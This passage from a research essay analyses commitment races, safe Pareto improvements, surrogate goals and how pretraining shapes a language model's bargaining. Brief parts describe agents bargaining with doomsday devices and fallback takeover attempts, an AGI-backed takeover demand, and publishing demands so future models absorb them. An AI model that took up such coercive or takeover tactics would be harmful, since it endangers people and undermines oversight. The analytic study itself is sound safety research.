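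*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) explains that in this model the cost is either zero or more than the whole pie is worth, so an agent turns out to be either free or bound. Crawford showed that disagreement can occur in equilibrium. When agents are unlikely to be bound, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

The reason is easiest to follow in a variant that Dutta analyses, where both costs become public after a clash. Each agent will be bound with probability h. In any compatible pair of demands, meaning two that add up to 10 or less, at least one agent, say Alice, gets 5 or less. She could demand nearly all 10 instead. If she turns out to be free, she can still accept what Bob's demand left for her, so she loses nothing. If she turns out to be bound, Bob will give way unless he is bound too. She then gets nearly 10 with probability 1 − h, which is better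 on average than 5 if h is below one half. No compatible pair is stable when commitments are this weak, because Alice risks little by demanding more.

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 paper, as Dutta describes it, chance alone decides whether each attempt to commit succeeds, and both sides always try for everything. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 10 units, each attempt succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and Bob is trying to commit to taking all 10. If Alice waits, she gets half when his attempt fails, or 0.5 units on average. If she also tries, she gets everything when only her attempt succeeds and half when both fail, which averages 0.95 units. Because Bob might fail, Alice does better by trying too, provided the attempt costs her less than 0.45 units. Both therefore try, and 81 per cent of the time both succeed and clash. In *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*,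 a 2022 survey of later work, Miettinen says the key finding is that costly commitments that may fail can make waste unavoidable.

This conclusion depends heavily on commitments being all or nothing. Dutta also considers costs of backing down that can take any value in a range, which both sides learn almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. A larger demand by Alice now weakens her own commitment, because it leaves Bob with less if he concedes and so makes him more likely to hold out. Demanding the whole pie is never an equilibrium, and if both sides face the same cost, they always reach agreement. An AI system that irreversibly rewrote its goals would be closer to the all-or-nothing case, while one that stood to lose some reputation by backing down would be closer to the second case.

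How long commitments last also matters. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both sides commit before each round of offers but release them if the round ends without a deal. The two sides reach agreement at once, and whoever responds to the first offer has an advantage. The proposer gains nothing by committing, because it can match its offer to the responder's commitment. Miettinen and Perea note that waste would return if commitments carried over into later rounds.

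### When waiting brings knowledge

In the pie game, an agent that waits learns only what the other has demanded. Research on business investment also considers what a firm can learn about the market by waiting. Spencer and Brander (1992), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility*, study a firm that can build capacity before or after it learns how strong demand will be. Building early forces its rival to adapt, but the firm can't change its capacity if it has misjudged the market. Ruble (2016), in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty*, reports that Spencer and Brander assume demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and find that committing early is better as long as uncertainty isn't too large.

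In Ruble's example, a unit of capacity costs 0.5 now and will later cost either 0.5 + a or 0.5 − a with equal probability. A firm that commits early expects a profit of 1/32, or about 0.031. If both firms wait, each expects (1 + 4a²)/36. This is about 0.028 when there is no uncertainty and rises with a, because a firm that waits can build more when capacity is cheap and less when it is expensive. By these formulas, waiting becomes better once a exceeds about 0.18, or 35 per cent of today's price.

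In Spencer and Brander's model, a firm must build either early or late. Ruble, following the economist Giovanni Maggi, lets the firm do some of each and shows that it should then build some capacity early unless costs might rise enough to shut down the whole industry.

Two firms facing this choice can end up in a race. *Fighting over Uncertain Demand* (Dewit and Leahy, 1999) models two firms that each decide whether to invest before or after they learn the state of the market. If the firms have equal costs, there are three possibilities.

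| Uncertainty about demand | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Low | Both commit, and both would earn more if both waited |
| Intermediate | Either both commit or both wait, and waiting is better for both |
| High | Both wait |

Enough uncertainty can therefore end a race without any agreement or refusal policy. At intermediate levels of uncertainty, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Matching a rival's commitment can make sense, because two firms that both commit earn less but still have a market to sell in. In the pie game, by contrast, an agent that expects its counterpart to commit should wait.

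Both firms also learn market demand on a fixed date, whatever they do. An AI system deciding how long to think about bargaining has no such date, and waiting may lead the other side to demand more. Ellingsen (1994), in *On Flexibility in Oligopoly*, describes a mild version of this problem in business, showing that just being able to wait for a rival's move can hurt a firm as much as having to move second.

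### What the models leave out

Agents in these models know everything their counterparts might do. Even Crawford's bargainers, who don't know whether they will be bound by their commitments, know the odds. If it had never occurred to Alice that Bob might commit early, she would act as though q were zero and always commit. Two agents like her would clash every time, even at d = 6, where they would clash only 4 per cent of the time in equilibrium.

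The agents in these models also can't alter themselves. In Crawford's model, chance determines whether an agent is bound, but a system that can edit its own code might decide this for itself, or even change what it wants. If Alice came to value a clash at more than 10 − d, committing would be her best choice whatever Bob did, and Bob would wait if he knew this and still had his original goals. The agents could then race to edit their values, and none of these models covers such a race.

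Finally, the clash rate of q² assumes that Alice and Bob choose independently. If either can predict the other, the symmetric equilibrium no longer describes what happens. For example, two copies of one system that decide by the same deterministic reasoning will always make the same choice, so they either both wait and get 5 each or both commit and get nothing.

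## Commitments that leave room to learn

The agents discussed so far either commit to a demand or wait. An agent could instead commit to something narrower, such as a way of revising its policy or a rule for what happens after a clash, and choose its demand later.

### Revising the prior

An updateless agent may meet a kind of counterpart that was missing from its prior, as Alice did when a predictor drove straight at her. Macé and colleagues call the agent closed-minded if it ignores the discovery and sticks to its plan. Closed-minded agents are hard to manipulate, but they may keep following plans made in ignorance. Sometimes the plan stops making sense, for instance if it relies on a move that turns out to be impossible.

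When an open-minded agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its prior as if it had known of that possibility from the start, and changes its policy to match. This differs from updating on the evidence. If Alice updated on seeing the predictor drive straight, she would swerve, since −1 is better than −10, and any predictor could exploit this. If she is open-minded, what she sees matters only because it makes her aware of a new possibility. She swerves only if her revised prior assigns more than 10 per cent probability to predictors who drive straight whatever she does.

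If Alice was certain that every predictor responds to her policy, no evidence can make her less certain under the usual rule for updating beliefs. To add the new possibility, she has to construct a new prior, with little to guide her. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, finds that an agent has much more freedom in responding to a new possibility than to new evidence. One popular rule preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities, but it doesn't set the probability of the new one, which decides whether Alice swerves. So two open-minded agents could discover the same possibility and adopt different policies.

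### Acting crazy on purpose

Kokotajlo objected that agents can influence each other's priors. Bob might commit to an outlandish strategy so that when Alice discovers it, she gives such strategies a lot of weight in her revised prior and concludes that she should have planned to give way. Agents who expected this to work would race to make outlandish commitments.

One of the essay's authors replied that Alice would be no worse off than if she had known about crazy predictors from the start. She would have wanted to swerve then too, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that. On this view, her open-mindedness only encourages others to tell her things she would have wanted to know. Kokotajlo asked why this was any better than ordinary exploitation, in which others threaten an agent because they have found out that it will give in.

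Whether Bob's trick works depends on how Alice sets her new prior. She needs to estimate how likely she is to face a counterpart who would drive straight even after foreseeing that she would not swerve. If Bob is only acting crazy, he isn't that kind of counterpart. His act may bring the crazy type to her attention, but it shouldn't make her think the type is common. But she would have to count any agents that really had bound themselves blindly because of a commitment race.

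Kokotajlo accepts that a reconstructed prior is probably harder to influence than an agent's current beliefs, since a move the agent had already thought of would not trigger a revision. An open-minded agent therefore loses some commitment power when a tactic surprises it, but not when the tactic is familiar. He is more doubtful about mathematical discoveries, because if Alice first hears of a statement by reading its proof, it is unclear what probability she should have given it beforehand. The author agrees, but considers this a problem for every theory that relies on such priors.

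Macé and colleagues also define an open-minded agent that refuses to revise its policy whenever doing so would make it exploitable. In the game with the predictor, this agent always drives straight, even if it now thinks the predictor was as likely to be crazy as not. They show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy its revised prior recommends, and they would rather accept some exploitation.

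### Demski's defence

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives a different reason for revising priors: an updateless agent may never learn. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and such a prior gives some weight to very strange possibilities. Demski imagines a Lizard World where the inhabitants greatly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse when Omega asks for $100.

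Suppose an agent's prior gives Lizard World a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the lizards pay $5 million for a policy of refusing Omega. Refusing is then worth 0.001 × $5,000,000 = $5,000, while paying is worth 0.999 × $4,950, or about $4,945. The agent therefore refuses Omega even on Earth, where there are no lizards. An ordinary agent would ignore the lizards once it knew it was on Earth. The updateless agent also knows it is on Earth, but still follows the policy that looked best before it found out.

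In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one reader suggested that a reasonable prior would give such worlds very little weight, and that choosing a prior is more a philosophical problem than a learning problem. Another said that worlds rewarding the opposite policy might cancel out the lizards. Demski admitted overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel.

One possible remedy is for the agent to stay updateless about recent facts but eventually act on every fact. It could learn to pay Omega whenever a new coin landed tails, but it would eventually stop paying if Omega came back every week to collect on the same toss. Demski doesn't necessarily endorse this rule, and it would be risky in a bargain. If Bob knew that Alice would eventually treat his demand for 9 units as a settled fact, he could make the demand and wait.

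The main argument concerns uncertainty about the prior itself. Suppose developers want to give an AI the prior that humans actually have, but can only narrow it down to two candidates. If the AI could work out which is right, and using an even mixture of the two would lead to disaster, the developers would want the AI to find out and then use the right one. Demski thinks agents are in much the same position with their own priors, because they are still learning which one they endorse.

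A reader replied that an ordinary updateless agent can handle this. Suppose an AI thinks it equally likely that it should value rainbows or puppies, and it will find out which before it has to act. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies do. The AI's best policy is to make whichever turns out to matter. Demski answered that this fails if each set of values also applies to what happens in the world where the other set is correct. The table shows the average value of each policy.

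| Policy | Values apply to one world | Values apply to both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Find out, then make what matters | 95 | 95 |

In the second case, the AI makes rainbows even after learning that it should value puppies.

Open-minded agents avoid some of these traps, but they still have to settle early on a way to tell a new possibility from ordinary evidence and on principles for setting a prior. In a comment on the original essay, one of its authors noted that an agent could also revise its prior by reflecting on those principles. This would let it correct deeper mistakes but would also give a persuasive counterpart something else to influence.

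### Fighting over the same demands at lower cost

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) leaves an agent free to choose its demand later and reduces the damage if demands clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) treats an SPI as a transformation of the programs that choose the agents' actions, and requires that it sometimes leave at least one agent better off. For instance, two countries on the brink of war over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as war would, without having to agree on who deserves it.

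DiGiovanni gives an example with higher stakes. Agents A and B are negotiating over the values of a successor AI, and each submits a program to a central server. A's program demands a 50 per cent share for A's values, whatever happens. B's program demands 80 per cent and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands are incompatible, so the device goes off.

Each agent could submit a renegotiation program instead. If only one does so, that program acts as the original would have. If both do, A still demands 50 per cent and B still demands 80, but after the refusal each proposes that they both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. The proposals match, so both agents follow them. They still fight, and one may lose everything, but neither has lowered its demand and the device stays unused.

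An SPI makes both agents better off only if their demands stay the same. In the pie game of the previous section, two agents could commit early to demanding 6 units, and each did so 20 per cent of the time. Suppose they now agree that each will get 3 units after a clash instead of nothing. If Bob commits with probability q, Alice expects 6(1 − q) + 3q from committing and 5(1 − q) + 4q from waiting. These are equal at q = 50 per cent, so each agent now commits half the time.

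| | Each commits early | Each expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing after a clash | 20% | 4.80 |
| 3 units each after a clash, same behaviour | 20% | 4.92 |
| 3 units each after a clash, new equilibrium | 50% | 4.50 |

The agreement therefore leaves both worse off once they adjust to it. An agent asked to join an SPI will want assurance that its counterpart won't become greedier as a result.

One possible assurance is participation independence, which requires Alice to make the same demand she would have made if Bob had not taken part. Bob can then join without weakening his position. DiGiovanni also considers foreknowledge independence, which requires Alice to make the same demand she would have made if she had known beforehand that Bob would not take part. In the last row of the table, the agents satisfy participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. Alice commits half the time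 whether or not Bob has joined, because she doesn't know which is the case when she chooses. She would have committed less often if she had known that he would stay out. DiGiovanni leaves open whether agents would insist on foreknowledge independence.

### Why a surrogate goal may have to come first

A surrogate goal can redirect threats away from what an AI's creator values. Suppose Bob threatens to destroy 4 units of Alice's resources, though he would lose 1 unit by doing so, and Alice gives in to such threats half the time. She builds a successor that also dislikes the broadcast of a certain meaningless message. The successor gives in to threats to broadcast the message half the time too, even though Bob would lose only 0.9 units by carrying one out. Bob now prefers to threaten the broadcast, because he is just as likely to get what he wants and loses slightly less if the successor refuses.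 If it refuses and he carries out the threat, Alice's resources survive.

Alice is no easier or harder to coerce than before, so she keeps her commitment power. But Bob has to believe that the successor will respond to the new threat as it would have to the old one. If he doubts this, Alice can compensate by having the successor respond to broadcasts that cost him even less. DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might be easier to verify than a renegotiation program, because a counterpart could check the change in goals without working out how the successor would have behaved in other circumstances.

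Alice may have to adopt the goal before she sets any demands, because otherwise she would set them knowing that a clash would do her little harm. This argument is strongest if counterparts insist on foreknowledge independence.

So there is a case for Alice committing early to one narrow change in her successor's values. The new goal leaves open how much to demand and what counts as fair, and the successor can study both at length. But a badly designed goal could itself do harm. For example, the successor might spend resources preventing broadcasts that nobody was threatening to make.

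### When agents would agree to take part

DiGiovanni and colleagues study games in which players simultaneously submit programs that can read each other's code. The players' beliefs about each other may be wrong. In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. They get payoffs of 3 and 1 if both choose the first slot, 1 and 3 if both choose the second, and 1 each if both choose the third. If they choose different slots, they don't meet and both get nothing. Each may insist on its favourite slot because it expects the other to yield.

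DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player can always replace its program with a renegotiating version without expecting to do worse, as long as it is certain that nobody will punish it for doing so. Here, no punishment means that when two programs do not end up renegotiating, each responds to the other's renegotiating version as it would have responded to the original.

But the programs must also propose the same alternative, so the assistants could end up in conflict over which fallback to choose. To reduce this risk, each program can name a set of acceptable outcomes, which may depend on the other's set, and the two then choose from the overlap. Under somewhat stronger assumptions about punishment, each player gets at least as much as in its worst efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other would make one player better off without making the other worse off. The efficient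 outcomes here are the first two slots, so each assistant is guaranteed a payoff of at least 1.

How much this guarantee helps depends on the game. When Alice and Bob divide the pie, one efficient division gives Alice nothing, which is also what she gets from a clash, so the guarantee doesn't help her. In the game of Chicken where a crash is worth −10, the worst efficient outcome for either driver is −1, so the guarantee would spare them most of the damage. It therefore mainly protects against conflicts that are worse than surrender.

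That protection could also make the drivers reckless. In the original game, Bob had reason to drive straight only if he thought Alice was more than 90 per cent likely to swerve. If a crash gave him −1, he would have reason to drive straight if there was any chance she would swerve. If both drove straight, each would get −1, compared with an average of −0.1 in the symmetric equilibrium of the original game.

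DiGiovanni and colleagues exclude this by assuming that each player is certain its counterpart won't bargain harder in response to the offer. In the later research agenda, DiGiovanni accepts that their algorithm needs work because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. Withholding the fallback from agents that bargain harder looks like a simple fix, but DiGiovanni has not yet formally confirmed that it works. Agents may also avoid examining each other closely for fear of learning too much, and might then treat everyone who uses SPIs as an easy target.

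The proofs also assume that the players commit independently, which leaves out much of what makes a commitment race dangerous. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need this assumption. But an agent that can broadcast its commitment first may have different incentives, which nobody has fully worked out.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

Few agents can inspect each other's code. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) that require only promises others can check by observing what happens. Courts or concern for reputation could enforce such promises, so the parties could be people or governments as well as AI systems.

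In the paper's main example, two countries dispute part of a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Either could also claim the whole seaway, including the other's waters, but by default neither would. If they agreed that one should take the whole seaway with its navy, that country would get a payoff of 8 and the other −1. Their total of 7 is higher than in any outcome they would otherwise reach, but neither wants to be the country that gets −1.

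The countries can instead agree to play a "token game". Each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices together. A lottery, with odds fixed in advance for each pair of choices, then decides what they will really do. For example, if the first country wrote "navy" and the second "announcement", the first gets the whole seaway with probability 2/3 and the second gets it otherwise. This lottery is worth 5 to the first country and 2 to the second.

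| First country, second country | Original dispute | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Navy, announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Announcement, navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Navy, navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff v in the original dispute becomes 0.6v + 2. (The paper gives −5.5 for the last row, but its formula gives −4, the expected payoff of an even lottery between war and joint control.) Both countries do at least as well in every row. The formula also shrinks all differences between payoffs in the same proportion, so choosing the navy is no more tempting than before. In either game, a country should choose its navy only if it thinks the probability that the other will choose an announcement is above 10/13, or about 77 per cent. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that players will make corresponding choices in both games.

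This keeps each side's bargaining power and avoids the recklessness that a softer crash would encourage. But in two-player games, a token game of this kind can't help if the original game has two or more outcomes that no lottery could improve on for one player without hurting the other. Alice and Bob's pie game has three such outcomes, since they might split the pie 5 and 5, or 6 and 4 in either direction.

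Two agents could still improve on a clash if both could credibly reveal what they would have done by default. They would then agree to change the outcome only where their choices clashed. Sauerberg and Oesterheld acknowledge that this requirement is demanding. Someone known to be copying a public figure's strategy could meet it, but most agents have no such public source for their choices.

A third kind of promise is to give up certain actions, as a country does when it scraps a weapon. Deciding whether any such promise would be an SPI is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game, though there is a fast one for token games that use lotteries. All these schemes require the parties to sign up before the conflict, but the parties can sign up before deciding how hard to bargain.

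### Not thinking about adversaries yet

Kokotajlo suggests that an agent could also restrict what it thinks about. It would keep improving its general reasoning, but put off thinking about what exploitative or hostile agents might do. It would first study commitment races and cooperation in general, and adopt bargaining strategies with good properties. He expects history to be useful here, because it shows how well different ideas of fairness worked in cultures where people could bind themselves by oath and lost status if they broke their word.

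The restriction relies on the difference between general knowledge about bargaining and knowledge about the specific counterpart. It doesn't have to work perfectly, since Bob has reason to demand 9 only if he thinks Alice is more than 56 per cent likely to learn his demand in time. But Bob has to know about the restriction, as in the Copenhagen experiment.

Alice also has to recognise a dangerous line of thought before she follows it. For instance, she needs some idea of how many agents commit unconditionally to decide whether a policy of never swerving is worth the risk. She might get this from statistics about many agents without learning anything specific about Bob, though in acausal bargaining she can't keep the two kinds of knowledge separate.

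The restriction can also work against open-mindedness, because an agent that avoids thinking about adversaries is less likely to imagine a crazy predictor before meeting one. Nor does the restriction help against a counterpart that has already committed without considering the agent.

A reader of Kokotajlo's essay proposed a commitment that an agent could make before learning about its counterparts. The agent would promise to settle each future bargain by agreeing with its counterpart on a model of the situation and applying a standard bargaining solution to it, unless the counterpart gave reasons for an exception that held up under a trusted process for weighing arguments. Kokotajlo liked the idea but thought this process should be based on general principles, not on which response would have the best consequences, because the agent might otherwise give in to bullies or become a bully. He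 also wanted a stronger reason to think the promise safe, because he had seen other attractive commitments turn out to be dangerous.

In the same discussion, DiGiovanni favoured leaving most bargaining decisions to smarter AIs and making sure SPIs were in place before it was too late. A surrogate goal fits this plan well, since Alice can adopt one without knowing anything about Bob. Renegotiation fits less easily, because she has to check Bob's program to see whether he is taking part, and may learn his demand in the process. To keep her commitment power, she would have to settle her own demand before she looked, or leave it to a program that ignores his demand.

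## What pretraining changes for a model that reflects later

In Kokotajlo's example of a disastrous commitment, two AGIs think briefly about game theory, bind themselves, and learn about each other only years later. A large language model learns in a different order. Its developers first pretrain it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, then train it to act as an assistant. By the time it can examine how it makes decisions, it has absorbed histories of wars and strikes, textbooks on game theory, and probably much of the debate about commitment races.

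A newly reflective model is one that begins to examine its own decision theory only after extensive pretraining. Hardly anyone has written about how such a model would fare in a commitment race. Kokotajlo, Wei Dai and Soto were mostly discussing AI systems in general, so applying their arguments to language models requires some inference.

### What the model already knows

Learning about bargaining before reflecting on it should make a model less likely to commit in ignorance. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs go to war because each has vowed to enforce a different standard of fairness. A model that has read an introduction to bargaining theory knows about both standards before it considers any such vow. Macé and colleagues worry that early-stage AGIs will hastily adopt a form of updatelessness that handles newly discovered possibilities badly. That worry is smaller if fewer possibilities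 are new. The model may also have read about surrogate goals and other safe Pareto improvements, which would make it less likely to rule them out by accident.

This knowledge need not weaken the model's bargaining position, because very little of it concerns particular counterparts. If Bob is a system that somebody will build next year, Alice can't learn his demand from accounts of past labor strikes. An agent that has to study bargaining from scratch gives its counterparts time to commit, but a newly reflective model has already done much of that studying before it has anything to bargain over.

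Pretraining seems to give a model some of the benefits of waiting without the usual loss of commitment power. This is an inference from the distinction between general knowledge and knowledge about a specific counterpart, and it is weakest for acausal bargaining, where that distinction is hard to draw.

### Inherited norms

Kokotajlo expects that realistic agents won't start out as consequentialists in his narrow sense unless somebody builds them that way, and that their history will have given them defences against exploitation. He gives human anger as an example. Someone who would seek revenge if their family were murdered arguably made that commitment at birth, and it can deter attackers even though the person never weighed its consequences. Kokotajlo says he has built-in commitments that served his ancestors well, and for now he would rather keep them than try to become something else.

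He also thinks that agents who understand commitment races will tend to move away from narrow consequentialism, because it gives others a reason to bully them. An agent has to understand the problem before somebody exploits it, and pretraining presumably makes that more likely.

Some human dispositions could reach a language model through its training text. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Modig and colleagues deny that language models want anything, but they describe tendencies that resemble preferences. Developers instil some of these deliberately, such as caution and politeness, while others emerge unintentionally from the pretraining text.

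If people's attitudes to unfair offers carry over through pretraining, a model might resist greed without a worked-out decision theory. People turn down low offers in the ultimatum game so often that a greedy Proposer would do better by splitting equally, and the same would be true against a model that merely copied them. Later training could weaken this defence. If developers reward a model for being accommodating, it may accept offers that most people would turn down.

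Kokotajlo doubts that any simple decision theory does well among many different agents, and thinks most people might do better. He suggests starting from a wise and virtuous person, imagining them without their remaining faults, and giving them a secure place to think, good tools and perhaps copies of themselves. A language model is closer to such a person than a formal decision theory is, at least in that it learned its habits from human writing. But that writing also records the habits of people who would make poor role models.

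### Inherited incompetence

Wei Dai doubts that human habits are good enough to copy. Many people give in to empty threats, such as the threat of hell, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. Dai also cites Newcomb's problem, in which an accurate predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave a second, smaller sum behind. Most philosophers seem inclined to take both the box and the smaller sum, and people who do so usually find the box empty. If AGIs learn from people or defer to them on such matters, Dai expects the AGIs to be about as incompetent.

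Kokotajlo agrees that people are bad at this but points out that society mostly functions. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. This is less reassuring for language models, because a model could pick up people's willingness to pay from its training text but would not gain the police protection that people have.

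Exploitation could also become much worse than it has been among people. Dai observes that human exploiters need their victims alive to work, can't make them so miserable that they rebel, and have to spend resources watching them. A superintelligent exploiter could avoid these limits by demanding that its victims build an AGI loyal to it and let that AGI take over. Histories of tribute and ransom mostly describe demands that the victims survived. A model that learned from these histories that giving in is usually bearable could make a fatal mistake by giving in to a demand like this.

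Dai fears that many future threats will be so far outside human experience that people, and AIs that learned from people, will handle them even worse than they handle present threats. Kokotajlo shares this worry, though he thinks AGIs that learn from people could in principle surpass them, and he expects AGIs to handle threats better than people do by default. If AGI does lead to a really nasty conflict on Earth, he thinks the two most likely causes are that AGIs defer to people and that people build naive consequentialists, knowingly or not.

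One remedy Dai suggests is for AIs to learn from people with better intuitions, such as alignment researchers, who are more likely to take only one box in Newcomb's problem. Developers could try this later in training by choosing whose judgement to reward. Dai's other remedy is to work out how people make progress in philosophy, so that an AI could improve on their answers. That looks much harder, and Dai notes that it will be harder still if decision theory has no simple and elegant solution.

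Reading about a problem is also different from thinking it through. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay knew of groups whose members ended up punishing each other because they were coordinating on slightly different principles, even though they were trying hard to be rational and some knew the research on how agents should reason. The same reader had once ruined a deal by understanding the principles behind it just too late. A language model that can correctly state two bargaining solutions might likewise fail to notice that its own vow depends on one of them.

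DiGiovanni argues that an agent can be good at solving problems alone, or at cooperating when everyone wants the same outcome, and still be bad at commitment races. Soto expects that an AGI with only today's human knowledge of game theory would be in much the same position as people are now. It could see that a few commitments were clearly good and a few clearly bad, but it would be unsure about most. It would then have to decide whether to think further, under pressure from the race to stop early. So pretraining shortens the period of ignorance that worries Kokotajlo but doesn't eliminate it.

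### Fewer mistakes, more commitments

Even if pretraining makes commitments wiser, that could encourage agents to commit more often. In the pie game, an early commitment to d units always succeeds if the other agent waits. Suppose instead that it fails with probability m, perhaps because the agent has overlooked something, and that failure leaves both agents with nothing. Let k = 1 − m be the probability that it succeeds.

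| | Bob waits | Bob commits early |
|---|---|---|
| Alice waits | 5, 5 | k(10 − d), kd |
| Alice commits early | kd, k(10 − d) | 0, 0 |

If Bob commits early with probability q, Alice expects kd(1 − q) from committing and 5(1 − q) + k(10 − d)q from waiting. These are equal when

q = (kd − 5)/(10k − 5).

If kd is 5 or less, neither agent gains by committing early, so both wait. The table gives the results of the symmetric equilibrium for a modest demand and a greedy one.

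| Chance of a misfire | Each commits early (d = 6) | Each expects (d = 6) | Each commits early (d = 9) | Each expects (d = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 5.00 | 0% | 5.00 |
| 40% | 0% | 5.00 | 40% | 3.24 |
| 20% | 0% | 5.00 | 73% | 1.92 |
| 10% | 10% | 4.86 | 78% | 1.82 |
| 0% | 20% | 4.80 | 80% | 1.80 |

At a demand of d = 6, a misfire rate of one in six or more stops early commitment. If both agents then learn to design their commitments better, they start to race, and both end up with less than 5. The same happens for every demand between 5 and 10. Once misfires are rare enough for anyone to commit early, reducing them further lowers both agents' expected payoffs.

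Each agent still has a reason to make its commitments more reliable. Suppose Alice's commitments to 6 units never misfire, while Bob's still fail 20 per cent of the time. Whatever Alice does, Bob does better by waiting, so she commits and gets 6 while he gets 4. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay made a similar point, describing commitment races as races in knowledge because an agent that can predict the consequences of its commitments risks less by making them. Kokotajlo replied that knowledge isn't always power, since an ignorant agent that commits can still beat a better-informed one that gives in.

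The calculation assumes that both agents know how often their commitments misfire. Suppose they believe that misfires never happen, but the true rate is 30 per cent. At d = 6, each will commit early a fifth of the time and get 4.32 units on average. If they learn the true rate, both will wait and get 5. Pretraining could therefore help by making a model more aware of how often commitments misfire, but it could also do harm by making the model better at designing commitments. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

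Agents that wait can still end the race by refusing unfair demands, but they have to refuse more often as commitments become more reliable. If k is the probability that a commitment holds, committing to 9 units stops being worthwhile when the agents that wait accept with a probability below 5/(9k). This threshold is about 69 per cent when a fifth of commitments fail and about 56 per cent when none do.

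### Learning from the same texts

Two models trained on much the same texts may have similar ideas about what is fair, which could make their early commitments compatible. For instance, each might demand 6 units from an agent that has waited but include the same clause for splitting the pie equally with another early committer.

Suppose there are no misfires, and that two early commitments are compatible with probability s. Each agent gets 5 if they are compatible and nothing if they clash. At d = 6, Alice expects 6(1 − q) + 5sq from committing and 5(1 − q) + 4q from waiting. The two are equal when q = 1/(5(1 − s)), for s up to 80 per cent. Above that, both agents always commit early, and each expects 5s.

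| Chance that commitments are compatible | Each commits early | Each expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 4.80 |
| 50% | 40% | 4.60 |
| 80% | 100% | 4.00 |
| 90% | 100% | 4.50 |
| 96% | 100% | 4.80 |
| 100% | 100% | 5.00 |

A moderate amount of agreement makes things worse, because it reduces the risk of committing early but doesn't remove it. The agents do better than they would with no agreement only if their commitments are compatible more than 96 per cent of the time. When demands are greedier, shared norms start to help at a lower level of compatibility. At d = 9, agents with no agreement expect only 1.8 units each, and they do better than that if compatibility is above 36 per cent.

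It is hard to guess how compatible the commitments of similar models would be. Two models that learned the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions from the same textbooks could still each prefer the one that gives it more.

### Commitments already in the training data

A model's training text may also contain information about specific counterparts. Governments announce that they will not pay ransoms, and AI developers publish documents on how they want their models to behave. Bob's developer could also publish his bargaining policy. If it did so before Alice's developers collected her training text, she might know Bob's demand before she first reflects on how to respond to demands. Any commitment she then made would come after she had learned his demand, even though she never chose to wait.

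Bob might therefore publish a demand so that future models will absorb it. He gains by demanding 9 if he is confident enough that Alice will learn of the demand in time, and a widely copied web page might give him that confidence. This is speculation, but the plan would require only ordinary publishing.

Publishing a demand does not make it believable, however. Anyone can write a threat, and the training text will contain many that nobody carried out. Bob would have to show that something binds him to his demand. He would also need Alice to adapt to it, which she may not do if she has inherited people's dislike of greedy offers.

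Developers could try to filter out such demands. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay similarly proposed that a driver in Chicken could wear a blindfold, so that the other driver would gain nothing by throwing out their steering wheel. Kokotajlo answered that the blindfold works in only one direction, because the other driver can still see the one wearing it. Similarly, even if Alice's developers hide Bob's demand from her, Bob may be able to predict her behavior from the texts they both learned from. The filter also protects her only if Bob knows about it. Filtering too broadly would remove histories of hard bargaining from which she could have learned something general.

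### A prior from before training

An updateless agent can know Bob's demand and still respond as it would have wanted to before learning it. If the demand appears in the training text, "before" means before pretraining, when the network had random weights and no beliefs about bargaining. A person who becomes updateless can at least remember what they thought earlier, but a newly reflective model would have to imagine what it would have believed if it had read nothing.

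Kokotajlo described a general form of this difficulty in reply to a reader who suggested that an agent should do whatever it would have committed to if it had considered the situation beforehand with its present intelligence. He replied that present intelligence includes a lot of accumulated wisdom, and it is unclear which parts to remove. An agent that keeps too much remembers that threats are likely, plans to give in, and becomes a coward, while one that removes too much commits to things that look stupid in retrospect. The problem seems worse for a language model because the same training produced both its knowledge of the world and its ability to reason, so it can't easily set aside the knowledge and keep the reasoning.

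The Lizard World example in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* shows what can go wrong if an updateless agent's prior is too broad. If the prior includes too much knowledge, such as how Omega's coin fell, the agent will turn down bets its developers would have endorsed.

A prior from before pretraining would have the opposite fault, because a model that had read nothing would have thought of hardly any of the possibilities that matter. In a more workable version, the model would keep every possibility it has read about, set aside the evidence about which ones are real, and assign new probabilities.

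Somebody would then have to choose those probabilities, and the choice could determine how the model bargains. In the earlier example with a demand for 9 units, Yudkowsky's refusal rule was better than always giving in if more than 10 per cent of counterparts would respond to it. The model should therefore give in if its prior puts the figure at 5 per cent, and refuse if its prior puts it at 30 per cent. It couldn't choose the prior using what it had read about real bargainers, because it is supposed to set that evidence aside.

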